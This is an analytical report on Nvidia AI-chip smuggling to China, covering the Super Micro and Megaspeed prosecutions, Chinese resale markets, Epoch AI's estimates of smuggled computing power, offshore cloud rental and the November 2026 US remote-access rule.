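Super Micro blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, roughly four months before Nvidia did and while the Commerce inquiry was still private. Keeping an inquiry private helps investigators gather evidence without warning the suspect, but other suppliers may go on selling to a company that the government already distrusts. Nvidia's list covered only its own business, whereas adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would have publicly warned every supplier and legally required them to obtain a licence.

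This may help explain why Megaspeed reportedly kept importing Nvidia chips after June 2025. Nvidia's partners could have had servers in stock or orders under way. The later imports show that a "no sell" listing did not quickly cut off the supply, but they are not enough on their own to conclude that Nvidia ignored its own decision.

Fortune reported on 3 December 2026 that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes. If so, Nvidia recognised that seeing a closed box proves very little about its contents. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang also told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

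That description fits many smuggling cases, where Nvidia has never heard of the buyer, but it fits Megaspeed less well, because Nvidia knew the company well enough to refuse it by name. The harder question is how closely Nvidia looked at Megaspeed before May 2025, when the relatively unknown company was buying tens of thousands of chips.

Jensen Huang has acknowledged a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He testified that it continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and after he learned that the Singapore authorities had detained her. The relationship gave the head of Nvidia a personal interest in a customer that the company was supposed to check, but it is not evidence that he helped anyone smuggle chips. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

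US officials have also accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. The New York Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported on 8 December that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. Those claims are separate from the export-control charges, and no court has tested them.

### The December indictment

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that prosecutors had added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant in the Super Micro case. Shao is the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors describe as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They say he paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. One of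 his companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Liaw and Shao visited Super Micro's California office together in early January 2025. After Super Micro blocked Megaspeed the following month, Liaw allegedly kept working with Shao to get it servers. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not become a customer because it could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

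If that message is genuine and prosecutors have read it correctly, it is among the strongest evidence in the case. Large sales often pass through intermediaries for innocent reasons, such as local tax or financing, but an innocent reason is much harder to find when a senior executive routes an order through another company knowing that his own compliance staff have refused the buyer.

On about 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", according to messages that Inquisitr quotes from the indictment. In July, after Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed, he told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and urged him to "quickly order 256 servers". He later sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 New York Times article with a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. These messages show that the two had a close business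 relationship and that Liaw knew of the public suspicion about Megaspeed by October at the latest. They are less direct evidence that he knew where particular servers were going.

The indictment connects people in the two cases, but adding their totals of $2.5 billion and $4.6 billion would give a number with no clear meaning. Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different companies, since Super Micro's staff had rejected Megaspeed while Company-1 was still buying. Some of the hardware ordered for Megaspeed's customers may never have appeared among Megaspeed's own imports. The sum would also include a lot of hardware that nobody has shown to be in China.

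| Person or company | Position on 8 December 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Charged, awaiting trial | Pleaded not guilty |
| Chang | Charged, fugitive | No plea |
| Sun | Convicted by guilty plea | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shao | Charged, fugitive, believed to be in China | No plea |
| Super Micro | Not charged | Blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Megaspeed | Not charged, under investigation | Says its business is "legitimate and lawful" |
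| Alice Huang | Not charged | Reuters could not reach her |
| Nvidia | Not charged | Says it is cooperating with the US government |

Super Micro says its employees deceived it. In March, its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the company had cut ties with the three men and that Liaw had left the board. The company appointed an acting chief compliance officer, and its independent directors opened an investigation. The compliance team's holds and its rejection of Megaspeed support the claim that part of the company was trying to obey the rules. But it is hard to call Liaw a "rogue" employee, because he co-founded the company and, as a board member, was partly responsible for overseeing everyone else.

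Megaspeed says it has procedures to comply with US export controls and is conducting an internal inquiry. The Singapore police found no offence, which counts in the company's favour but doesn't settle the American case, because the police apply Singapore's law and not US export rules.

Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The indictment came the following week. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia had by then told the US securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late, because it was examining possible export-control violations and reviewing its disclosures. Such a review does not mean that Nvidia had found anything wrong, but it suggests that the company did not consider its earlier enquiries conclusive.

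### Which checks did insiders defeat?

If prosecutors are right, the clearest insider failure came after Super Micro's compliance team had found the problem. The team held Company-1's shipments and turned Megaspeed away, which seems to have been good judgement. But people who wanted the sales could get a hold lifted, influence the choice of auditor, or send the rejected buyer's order through another company. More red-flag training would not have helped much, but a rule that only the compliance team can lift a hold or choose an auditor might have, provided that a board member could not overrule it.

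Other checks would probably have failed even without an insider. The front companies in the earlier cases got past end-user statements and list screening without one, and Company-1 could have done the same. Its executives could also have forged a lease, although someone inside Super Micro would have known better what the auditors wanted to see.

The dummy servers belong mostly in this group too. Chang could influence an audit by his own employer, but neither he nor Liaw had authority over the Commerce Department's inspection in December 2025. The two people accused of preparing the warehouse for it were brokers. Any buyer with enough warning and the money for replicas could try the same thing. Inspectors could make it much harder by arriving unannounced, choosing servers at random and asking to see them run, since a dummy cannot compute.

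Refusing a buyer by name has a similar weakness. Liaw allegedly knew that Super Micro had rejected Megaspeed, which made it easy for him to suggest buying through an intermediary. But Shao is also accused of using his own companies as fronts, and a determined buyer could have found a Japanese intermediary without Liaw. Nvidia's "no sell" list likewise could stop orders from Megaspeed but not from a company that concealed its connection with Megaspeed.

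The government had no routine chance to examine these orders in advance because exporters generally did not need a licence to ship the servers to Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule partly closes that gap, but it would not have covered the alleged Japanese order because Japan is not one of the countries BIS added.

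## Who buys smuggled chips in China, and how many have arrived?

The false leases, new labels and dummy servers in these cases were meant to deceive people outside China. Sellers inside China have much less to hide, because reselling a US-controlled chip there is not a crime. They advertise, quote prices and sometimes talk to foreign reporters. Researchers have combined that reporting with the US court cases to estimate how many chips have reached China.

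### The resale market

By July 2023, nine months after the first controls took effect, anyone could buy banned Nvidia processors on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping app, according to *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023). Two years later Steve Burke, who runs the hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus, searched the wholesale site Alibaba for banned chips by name. "They're everywhere," he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In November 2026 Chinese companies were still offering restricted chips on their websites and in product catalogues, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

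Many of the sellers are general traders. Burke met a man who ran a trading company alone and did not know which Nvidia cards the US government had banned. When Burke told him that one gaming card was banned, he was baffled, because he could buy it on the market. He got his stock from people in the United States, some of whom bought cards from private sellers on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace.

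Other brokers work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI summarises two newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them, many of whom sold dozens of chips a month. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

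The largest deal by one broker in Epoch AI's list of cases was for 4,800 chips. Another broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. That order was so large that Nvidia sent its own staff to the site to check that the equipment was installed properly.

By 2025 the market had moved on to newer chips. In May, shortly after the US government stopped sales of the H20, several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups, according to the Financial Times article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Drawing on dozens of sales contracts, the newspaper described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market. The $1 billion in the title covers roughly three months, and one reseller accounted for almost $400 million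 of it.

Chips also need maintenance, and smuggled ones are awkward to send back to the manufacturer. Burke visited a repair shop that fixes all kinds of graphics cards, including export-controlled ones. He explained that the processor rarely fails. The fault is usually in a small component on the board that costs a few cents, and replacing it keeps an expensive chip in use. The shop also adds memory, which makes the cards better at running AI models. With such repairs, most of the chips smuggled since 2022 could still be working, so a running total of arrivals is a fair guide to what China has now.

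### What a smuggled chip costs

Nvidia does not normally publish prices for its data-centre chips, so the best comparison is what an ordinary American buyer pays. Hao Global paid Lenovo about $22,500 per H100 in October 2024. Brokers in China charged more, but their markups varied widely. In Epoch AI's list, one batch of about 2,000 chips, priced at about $50 million from the manufacturer, sold for $103 million, roughly double. The 4,800-chip batch, priced at $180 million, sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%.

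Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that in spring 2025 an industry executive put the usual markup on smuggled chips at 30–50%, which is fairly modest for contraband. If the executive was right, most shipments must have been arriving, because a smuggler who lost one in three would need a 50% markup just to break even, before paying for front companies and freight through several countries.

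The newest prices come from 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 that Reuters reviewed. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) gives the contract values. Each price in the table is the contract value divided by the number of chips, converted at the exchange rate Reuters used. The last column adjusts for speed, since an A100 or A800 is about a third as fast as an H100.

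| 2026 purchase | Chips | Yuan per chip | Dollars per chip | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 A100s | 80,800 | 11,400 | 35,900 |
| April | 4 A800s | 122,250 | 17,200 | 54,300 |
| September | 3 H100s | 256,600 | 36,100 | 36,100 |
| October | 2 H200s | 437,350 | 61,500 | 61,500 |

The Chinese university paid 60% more per H100 than Hao Global had two years earlier. The comparison is rough because the university bought three chips and Hao Global bought 480. If the university's price included China's 13% value-added tax, the markup without tax was about 42%, which is within the executive's range.

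The A100 and the H100 cost almost exactly the same per unit of computing power, even though the A100 is a six-year-old design. The H200 costs 70% more than the H100 for the same processing speed, presumably because its memory is larger and faster. The A800's price is harder to explain, since its slower links should make it worth less than an A100. The two purchases may have involved versions with different amounts of memory, or one buyer may have got a worse deal.

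Renting is cheap compared with buying. One university paid 441,700 yuan to use a server with eight H200s for seven months, or about 10.8 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour. At that rate, the price of one H200 in the table would pay for more than four and a half years of continuous use. The owners of the rented servers probably either bought their chips for much less or keep the machines outside China, where no smuggler's markup applies. Baptista found little in the records about where the rented servers were.

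### Universities and research institutes

Chinese public institutions have to announce the winners of many contracts, so universities are the best-documented buyers. C4ADS (2026) searched government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars each and came through suppliers without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

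Some buyers are on the Entity List. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the list since 2001, and since 2019 BIS has refused most licences to supply it. It bought the two H200s in the table for its management school. Its cybersecurity school rented H200 servers to adapt AI models, and another of its institutes bought time on at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Beihang University, which works on military aviation and space programmes, bought the four A800s. None of the universities answered Reuters' questions.

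CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026). Two of them, both with military ties, had done so within the previous few months.

These records show that a blacklisted university can get the chips, but they do not always show that the chips were smuggled. The A100s and A800s may be old stock that entered China lawfully before the bans of October 2022 and October 2023. The H200 purchases are stronger evidence of smuggling, because BIS began licensing H200s for China only in mid-January 2026, under rules meant to keep them from blacklisted institutions. An H200 that reached Northwestern Polytechnical in October had therefore either entered China without a licence or gone to a customer the licence did not allow. The H200 servers that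 the cybersecurity school rented in January probably did not contain licensed imports, because hardly any could have arrived by then.

Using trade records, C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) had earlier identified six such shipments, worth $642,060 in total, headed to two Chinese companies.

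The 56 chips that C4ADS found are a tiny quantity, enough to fill seven servers, and the appliance maker's single order was more than forty times as large. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that a document named explicitly. Private companies don't have to publish their purchases, so universities probably look like more important customers than they are.

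### AI companies

The evidence is less direct for companies that train large models, the customers who matter most for AI development. US officials and press reports have alleged that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that includes the B200. The press reports include claims that smugglers supplied them. The US government has never licensed Blackwell data-centre chips for China.

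Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence in November 2026. Before training a model, developers fill it with random numbers, which a given chip produces in a repeatable way that can differ between chip generations. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of them in the finished weights. The researchers recovered these traces from published models and looked for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200. The researchers repeated the match on real Blackwell chips for one DeepSeek model and one Moonshot model.

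This is good evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, but weaker evidence that they trained models on those chips, because a developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on others. It is not evidence of smuggling, because a B200 rented in Malaysia would leave the same traces as one smuggled into Hangzhou.

The evidence about Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is more specific about location. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Chinese financing filings describe the company as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The owner of the servers is a company that distributes drones, and it got them from a firm owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, Moonshot neither imported nor bought the chips, and any record of the sale would list a buyer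 with no connection to AI.

### Counting from the sellers' side

Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of the total in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Chips that China imported legally or made itself came to roughly 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips would therefore be about a third of the computing power in the country at the median, a fifth at the bottom of the interval, and more than half at the top.

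The estimate combines two methods. One multiplies the number of resale vendors by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI took most of the inputs from a study of 2024 by Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024.

Ranges as wide as these call for a midpoint in terms of ratios. For the vendors it is 75.5, which is about twice 38 and half of 150. For sales it is about 1,565, which is 7.7 times the bottom figure and the same factor below the top one. Multiplying the two gives:

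75.5 vendors × 1,565 chips ≈ 118,000 chips

Some companies arrange their own smuggling and never use a broker whom a journalist could find. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of chips go through middlemen, with a range from 57% to 96%, so the total has to be larger:

118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips in 2024

A typical vendor in this calculation sells about 130 chips a month, which fits reasonably well with the newspapers' reports of small shops and occasional orders for hundreds. A few very large dealers pull the average well above that, to about 2,700 chips a year (225 a month) with Epoch AI's range. This is one reason Epoch AI's simulations produce higher totals than the midpoint does.

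The inputs for 2025 are less certain. Fewer reporters counted vendors that year, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to 20–200. It also allowed for much bigger dealers during the months when H20 sales were halted, to account for the $400 million reseller. Across both years, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The calculation could easily be too high. Brokers often advertise goods they do not yet have, so two vendors may be offering the same server. Vendors may also sell to each other before a final customer takes delivery, and a vendor talking to a reporter has some reason to exaggerate his sales.

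### Counting from the cases

The second method starts outside China and counts chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed. The remaining allegations from 2024 and 2025 total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

To correct for exaggerated allegations and missed cases, Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate and that only about 25% of smuggling had come to light:

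282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median for this method is much lower, about 530,000, because it also discounts individual cases. The two largest cases, Super Micro at 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed at 111,000, make up almost nine-tenths of the raw total. For Super Micro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's audit reached China.

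Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 from all the other cases brings the total to about 191,000, which the same two corrections raise to roughly 610,000. Most of the remaining gap between that and 530,000 probably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from how the simulation combines uneven ranges.

Because of the two corrections, every alleged H100e adds 3.2 H100e to the estimate, which gives the Megaspeed audit an uncomfortable amount of influence. If Nvidia was right when it later said it had found substantially all of the missing chips, the same calculation gives about 430,000 H100e. If all 50,000 chips went to China, it gives about 790,000. Most of that difference of more than 350,000 H100e is assumed smuggling by parties other than Megaspeed.

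### How much smuggling comes to light?

The detection rate is the weakest input, and Epoch AI gives two 90% ranges for it, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. The medians are nearly identical, at 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it does change the low end of the estimate. Starting from the 191,000 H100e above, the total would be 1.5 million with 10% detection, about 255,000 with 60% and 191,000 with 80%.

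Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI instead used research on other hidden crimes, which puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave invoices and bank transfers, and catching them once can reveal years of earlier sales. The Houston and Earthmade cases fit that description. The argument is weaker for deals wholly within Southeast Asia, where American investigators see few of the records.

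There is also reason to think 25% is too low. Epoch AI's estimate depends on the share of smuggled chips that have been found, and large schemes are easier to notice than small ones. A buyer who takes thousands of servers attracts auditors, rivals and journalists, while a trader with six A100s may never be noticed. If Super Micro and Megaspeed are the two biggest schemes, investigators could have missed most smugglers and still have found most of the smuggled chips. But if a third scheme of that size is still hidden, 25% could be about right.

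Epoch AI combines its two methods by averaging random results from each, with more weight on the court cases and press investigations. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure of 700,000 than to the more heavily weighted 530,000, because a single high result pulls up any average it enters. For example, if each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million, each would have a median of 500,000, but the nine possible averages of one result from each would have a median of 900,000.

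The effect is far smaller with Epoch AI's real numbers. The midpoint between the two medians is a little over 600,000, and a difference of 50,000 is trivial compared with the width of the interval. The narrower interval is more questionable. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only if their errors are largely unrelated, but both methods rely partly on the same reporters and brokers.

### Do other estimates agree?

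The CNAS study put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, projected that figure forward and arrived at 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's comparison, in thousands, looks like this:

| | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136 (CNAS) | 169 |
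| Chips in 2025 | 216 (ChinaTalk) | 280 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103 (CNAS) | 159 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312 (ChinaTalk) | 480 |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS result, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and sales in 2024 from the same study. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only the part of Epoch AI's work that starts from diversion cases doesn't rely on the CNAS study.

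The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes smugglers were moving newer models. It puts H100s and H200s at about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, against 67% in the CNAS study, and thinks Blackwells made up around half in 2025. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between the two years while their total computing power tripled, mostly because the chips were newer.

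Customs statistics provide a check that does not depend on brokers or prosecutors. A server shipped from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Juniewicz's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this pattern because smugglers have much more reason to mislead the Malaysian authorities than the Chinese ones.

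At $280,000 a server, as in the Earthmade case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 chips. With the mix of newer chips that Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro, it would buy about 180,000 H100e. The gap could have other explanations, since countries often classify and value the same goods differently, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, a gap this large on one route makes it unlikely that smuggling is negligible, and it is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100e.

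### What has emerged since April 2026

Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, and later estimates measure somewhat different things. In November 2026 Grunewald wrote that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new American licences. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 alone is seven times that.

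New allegations about the earlier period have also appeared. The Earthmade indictment, which was not among Epoch AI's cases, concerns more than $300 million worth of servers from 2023 and 2024. Two people who know Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, bringing about 240,000 banned chips into China. Prosecutors have not charged her, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of these chips are among those Megaspeed bought.

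If the claim is true, the chips arrived before 2026, and most are not already on Epoch AI's list, the number of chips allegedly diverted would rise from 157,000 to nearly 400,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, detected or not, is 466,000. A count near 400,000 would mean either that investigators and reporters had already found most of the smuggled chips or that the real total was well above the median.

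## How do Chinese companies use restricted chips without importing them?

A developer in Hangzhou can connect over a network to Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia or Japan and train a model on them. This was usually lawful until November 2026. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips does not include chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

### How offshore rental works

A cloud company outside China buys the servers and installs them in a data centre, which may belong to another firm that supplies the building, power and cooling. The Chinese company rents the servers, by the hour or for several years. Its engineers log in from China and can do almost everything they could do with servers on site, except physically remove them.

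Running a finished model on chips rented abroad is easy because a question and its answer contain very little data. Training is harder because the developer must first get the training data to the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Flying the drives there made sense because sending 80 terabytes takes just over a week at one gigabit per second, and two and a half months at a tenth of that speed.

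The engineers planned to bring home several hundred gigabytes, including the weights of the trained model. Downloading that much data would take about an hour at one gigabit per second. The company is paying for the trained model, which is much easier to move across a border than the chips or the training data.

### Why renting was generally lawful

American export controls apply when an item changes hands or crosses a border, and a rented chip does neither. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of foreigners who used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it. It did not regard a customer who got the result of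 a calculation as having received the machine. The 2009 opinion predated the practice of renting thousands of chips to train a language model.

The most important limit was the headquarters test, which has applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 17 November 2023. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could not buy H100s for a building in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company that had bought them. BIS restated the license requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement stayed fully in force when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, though some companies had apparently hoped it had lapsed.

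Whether a supplier needs a licence could also depend on the customer's purpose. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

A cloud company that obtained its servers by lying about its owner also could not make them legal by renting them out, because American law forbids people to deal in goods they know were exported unlawfully. Investigators therefore care how Megaspeed got its chips as well as who used them.

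BIS now takes a stricter view of some older arrangements. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Companies and their lawyers understood these arrangements to be generally lawful, but BIS may dispute that in particular cases.

### The main known arrangements

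In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that the practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 that April. China limits the export of personal data, so companies still did some work with Chinese customers' data at home.

The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought them for around $100 million from an American server maker part-owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Tencent reportedly contracted through a third party to use most of a Japanese cloud company's 15,000 Blackwell chips. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips that a cloud company would install in Malaysia. None of these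 reports accused the companies of moving the chips into China.

| Chinese user | Location | Blackwell chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Japan | up to 15,000 | 37,500 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 |

The last column is the third multiplied by 2.5, the usual H100e factor for a B200. The three deals total about 133,000 H100e, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

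### How much computing power does renting add?

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate counts a chip rented in Malaysia as if it were in China. This is reasonable for measuring what Chinese developers can do today, but less so for measuring what they could do in a crisis, when the owner might switch the chip off.

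Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how much rented power the estimate implies. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips came to about 1.2 million H100e. If they were 52% of the total, the other 48% would be about 1.1 million. Taking away the median of 660,000 for smuggled chips leaves:

1,110,000 − 660,000 ≈ 450,000 H100e used remotely

The estimate for rented chips depends heavily on the estimate for smuggled ones. If the smuggled total is 290,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the rented total would have to be about 820,000. If it is 1.6 million, the top of the interval, smuggled chips alone would make up more than half of the overall total. All the components have also changed since 2025, so this calculation only checks the order of magnitude and does not reconstruct Grunewald's method.

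The three deals in the table would supply less than a third of 450,000 H100e, even if every chip were already running. Either reporters have missed a lot of offshore rental, which is quite plausible for ordinary commercial contracts, or the true share is somewhat below half.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS made large-scale remote access subject to licensing through an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is odd because BIS will have to enforce it.

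The rule controls hardware according to what the data centre will do with it, without declaring that using a chip over a network is an export. Morrison Foerster explains that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or others covered by the headquarters test.

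"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, using the same measure of speed as the chip controls. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100s each, or around 300 B200s. INF Tech's reported arrangement is about eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned one is more than a hundred times. The 300 servers in the hard-drive story would be about three times the threshold if each held eight H100s.

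Companies can still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. The run would take five months on 760 of these chips. A developer trying to match the best models of late 2026 would need far more chips, but 760 are enough to adapt existing models or run them for many users.

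The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. This stops an operator from dividing one large cluster into small pieces on paper. The rule still seems to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Training one model across such sites would be slow and difficult, but each site could run copies of a finished model because the copies don't need to communicate.

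The rule also applies to data centres that already own their chips. If an operator bought chips for a Malaysian bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would mainly affect future chip purchases, and a cloud company that cannot buy new Nvidia chips will soon struggle to compete.

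The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other added countries lets BIS examine many of these data centres before the chips arrive. The requirement's exemption for American-owned buyers does not cover remote access, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia also needs a licence to serve ByteDance above the threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

The new requirement does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips in the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a server that goes from a Texas factory to a Texas data centre is none of these. American investigators can question such a data centre much more easily than one in Jakarta, though.

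The rule also has an exception for what Morrison Foerster calls a "commercial recommender", presumably the kind of system that picks the next video on TikTok. ByteDance needs many chips for that purpose. Similar chips can train a language model, so the exception will be hard to enforce unless someone checks what the machines are running.

The rule also does not stop a Chinese company from sending a trained model back to China. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, since rescinded, would have made cloud companies partly responsible for such exports. A provider that helped a customer train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

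The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit power to control the remote use of a chip, whoever owns the hardware and wherever it is. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not. Such a law would fill the gap for data centres in the United States, and it would be harder to challenge in court than a rule that controls remote use indirectly, through transfers of hardware.

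### How is a landlord to find the real customer?

As with chip sales, the licence requirement depends on "knowledge", so the data centre has to establish where its customer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it. This is easy for a subsidiary with ByteDance in its name. The company in the hard-drive story was harder to identify. The Wall Street Journal reported that it first rented through a Singapore subsidiary, then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The Malaysian data centre had asked for the change to avoid scrutiny.

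A company that rents out chips can, if it wants to, learn more about who is using them than a chip seller can. The seller deals with a customer once, while the rental company deals with it every day and can see where logins come from, who pays the bills and whose engineers visit the data centre. None of this is conclusive, since a VPN can disguise a login's location and a Singapore company may well employ engineers in Shanghai. But the rental company has good reason to question a customer that claims to be a small Malaysian firm, uses 2,000 chips around the clock and sends all its data to Beijing.

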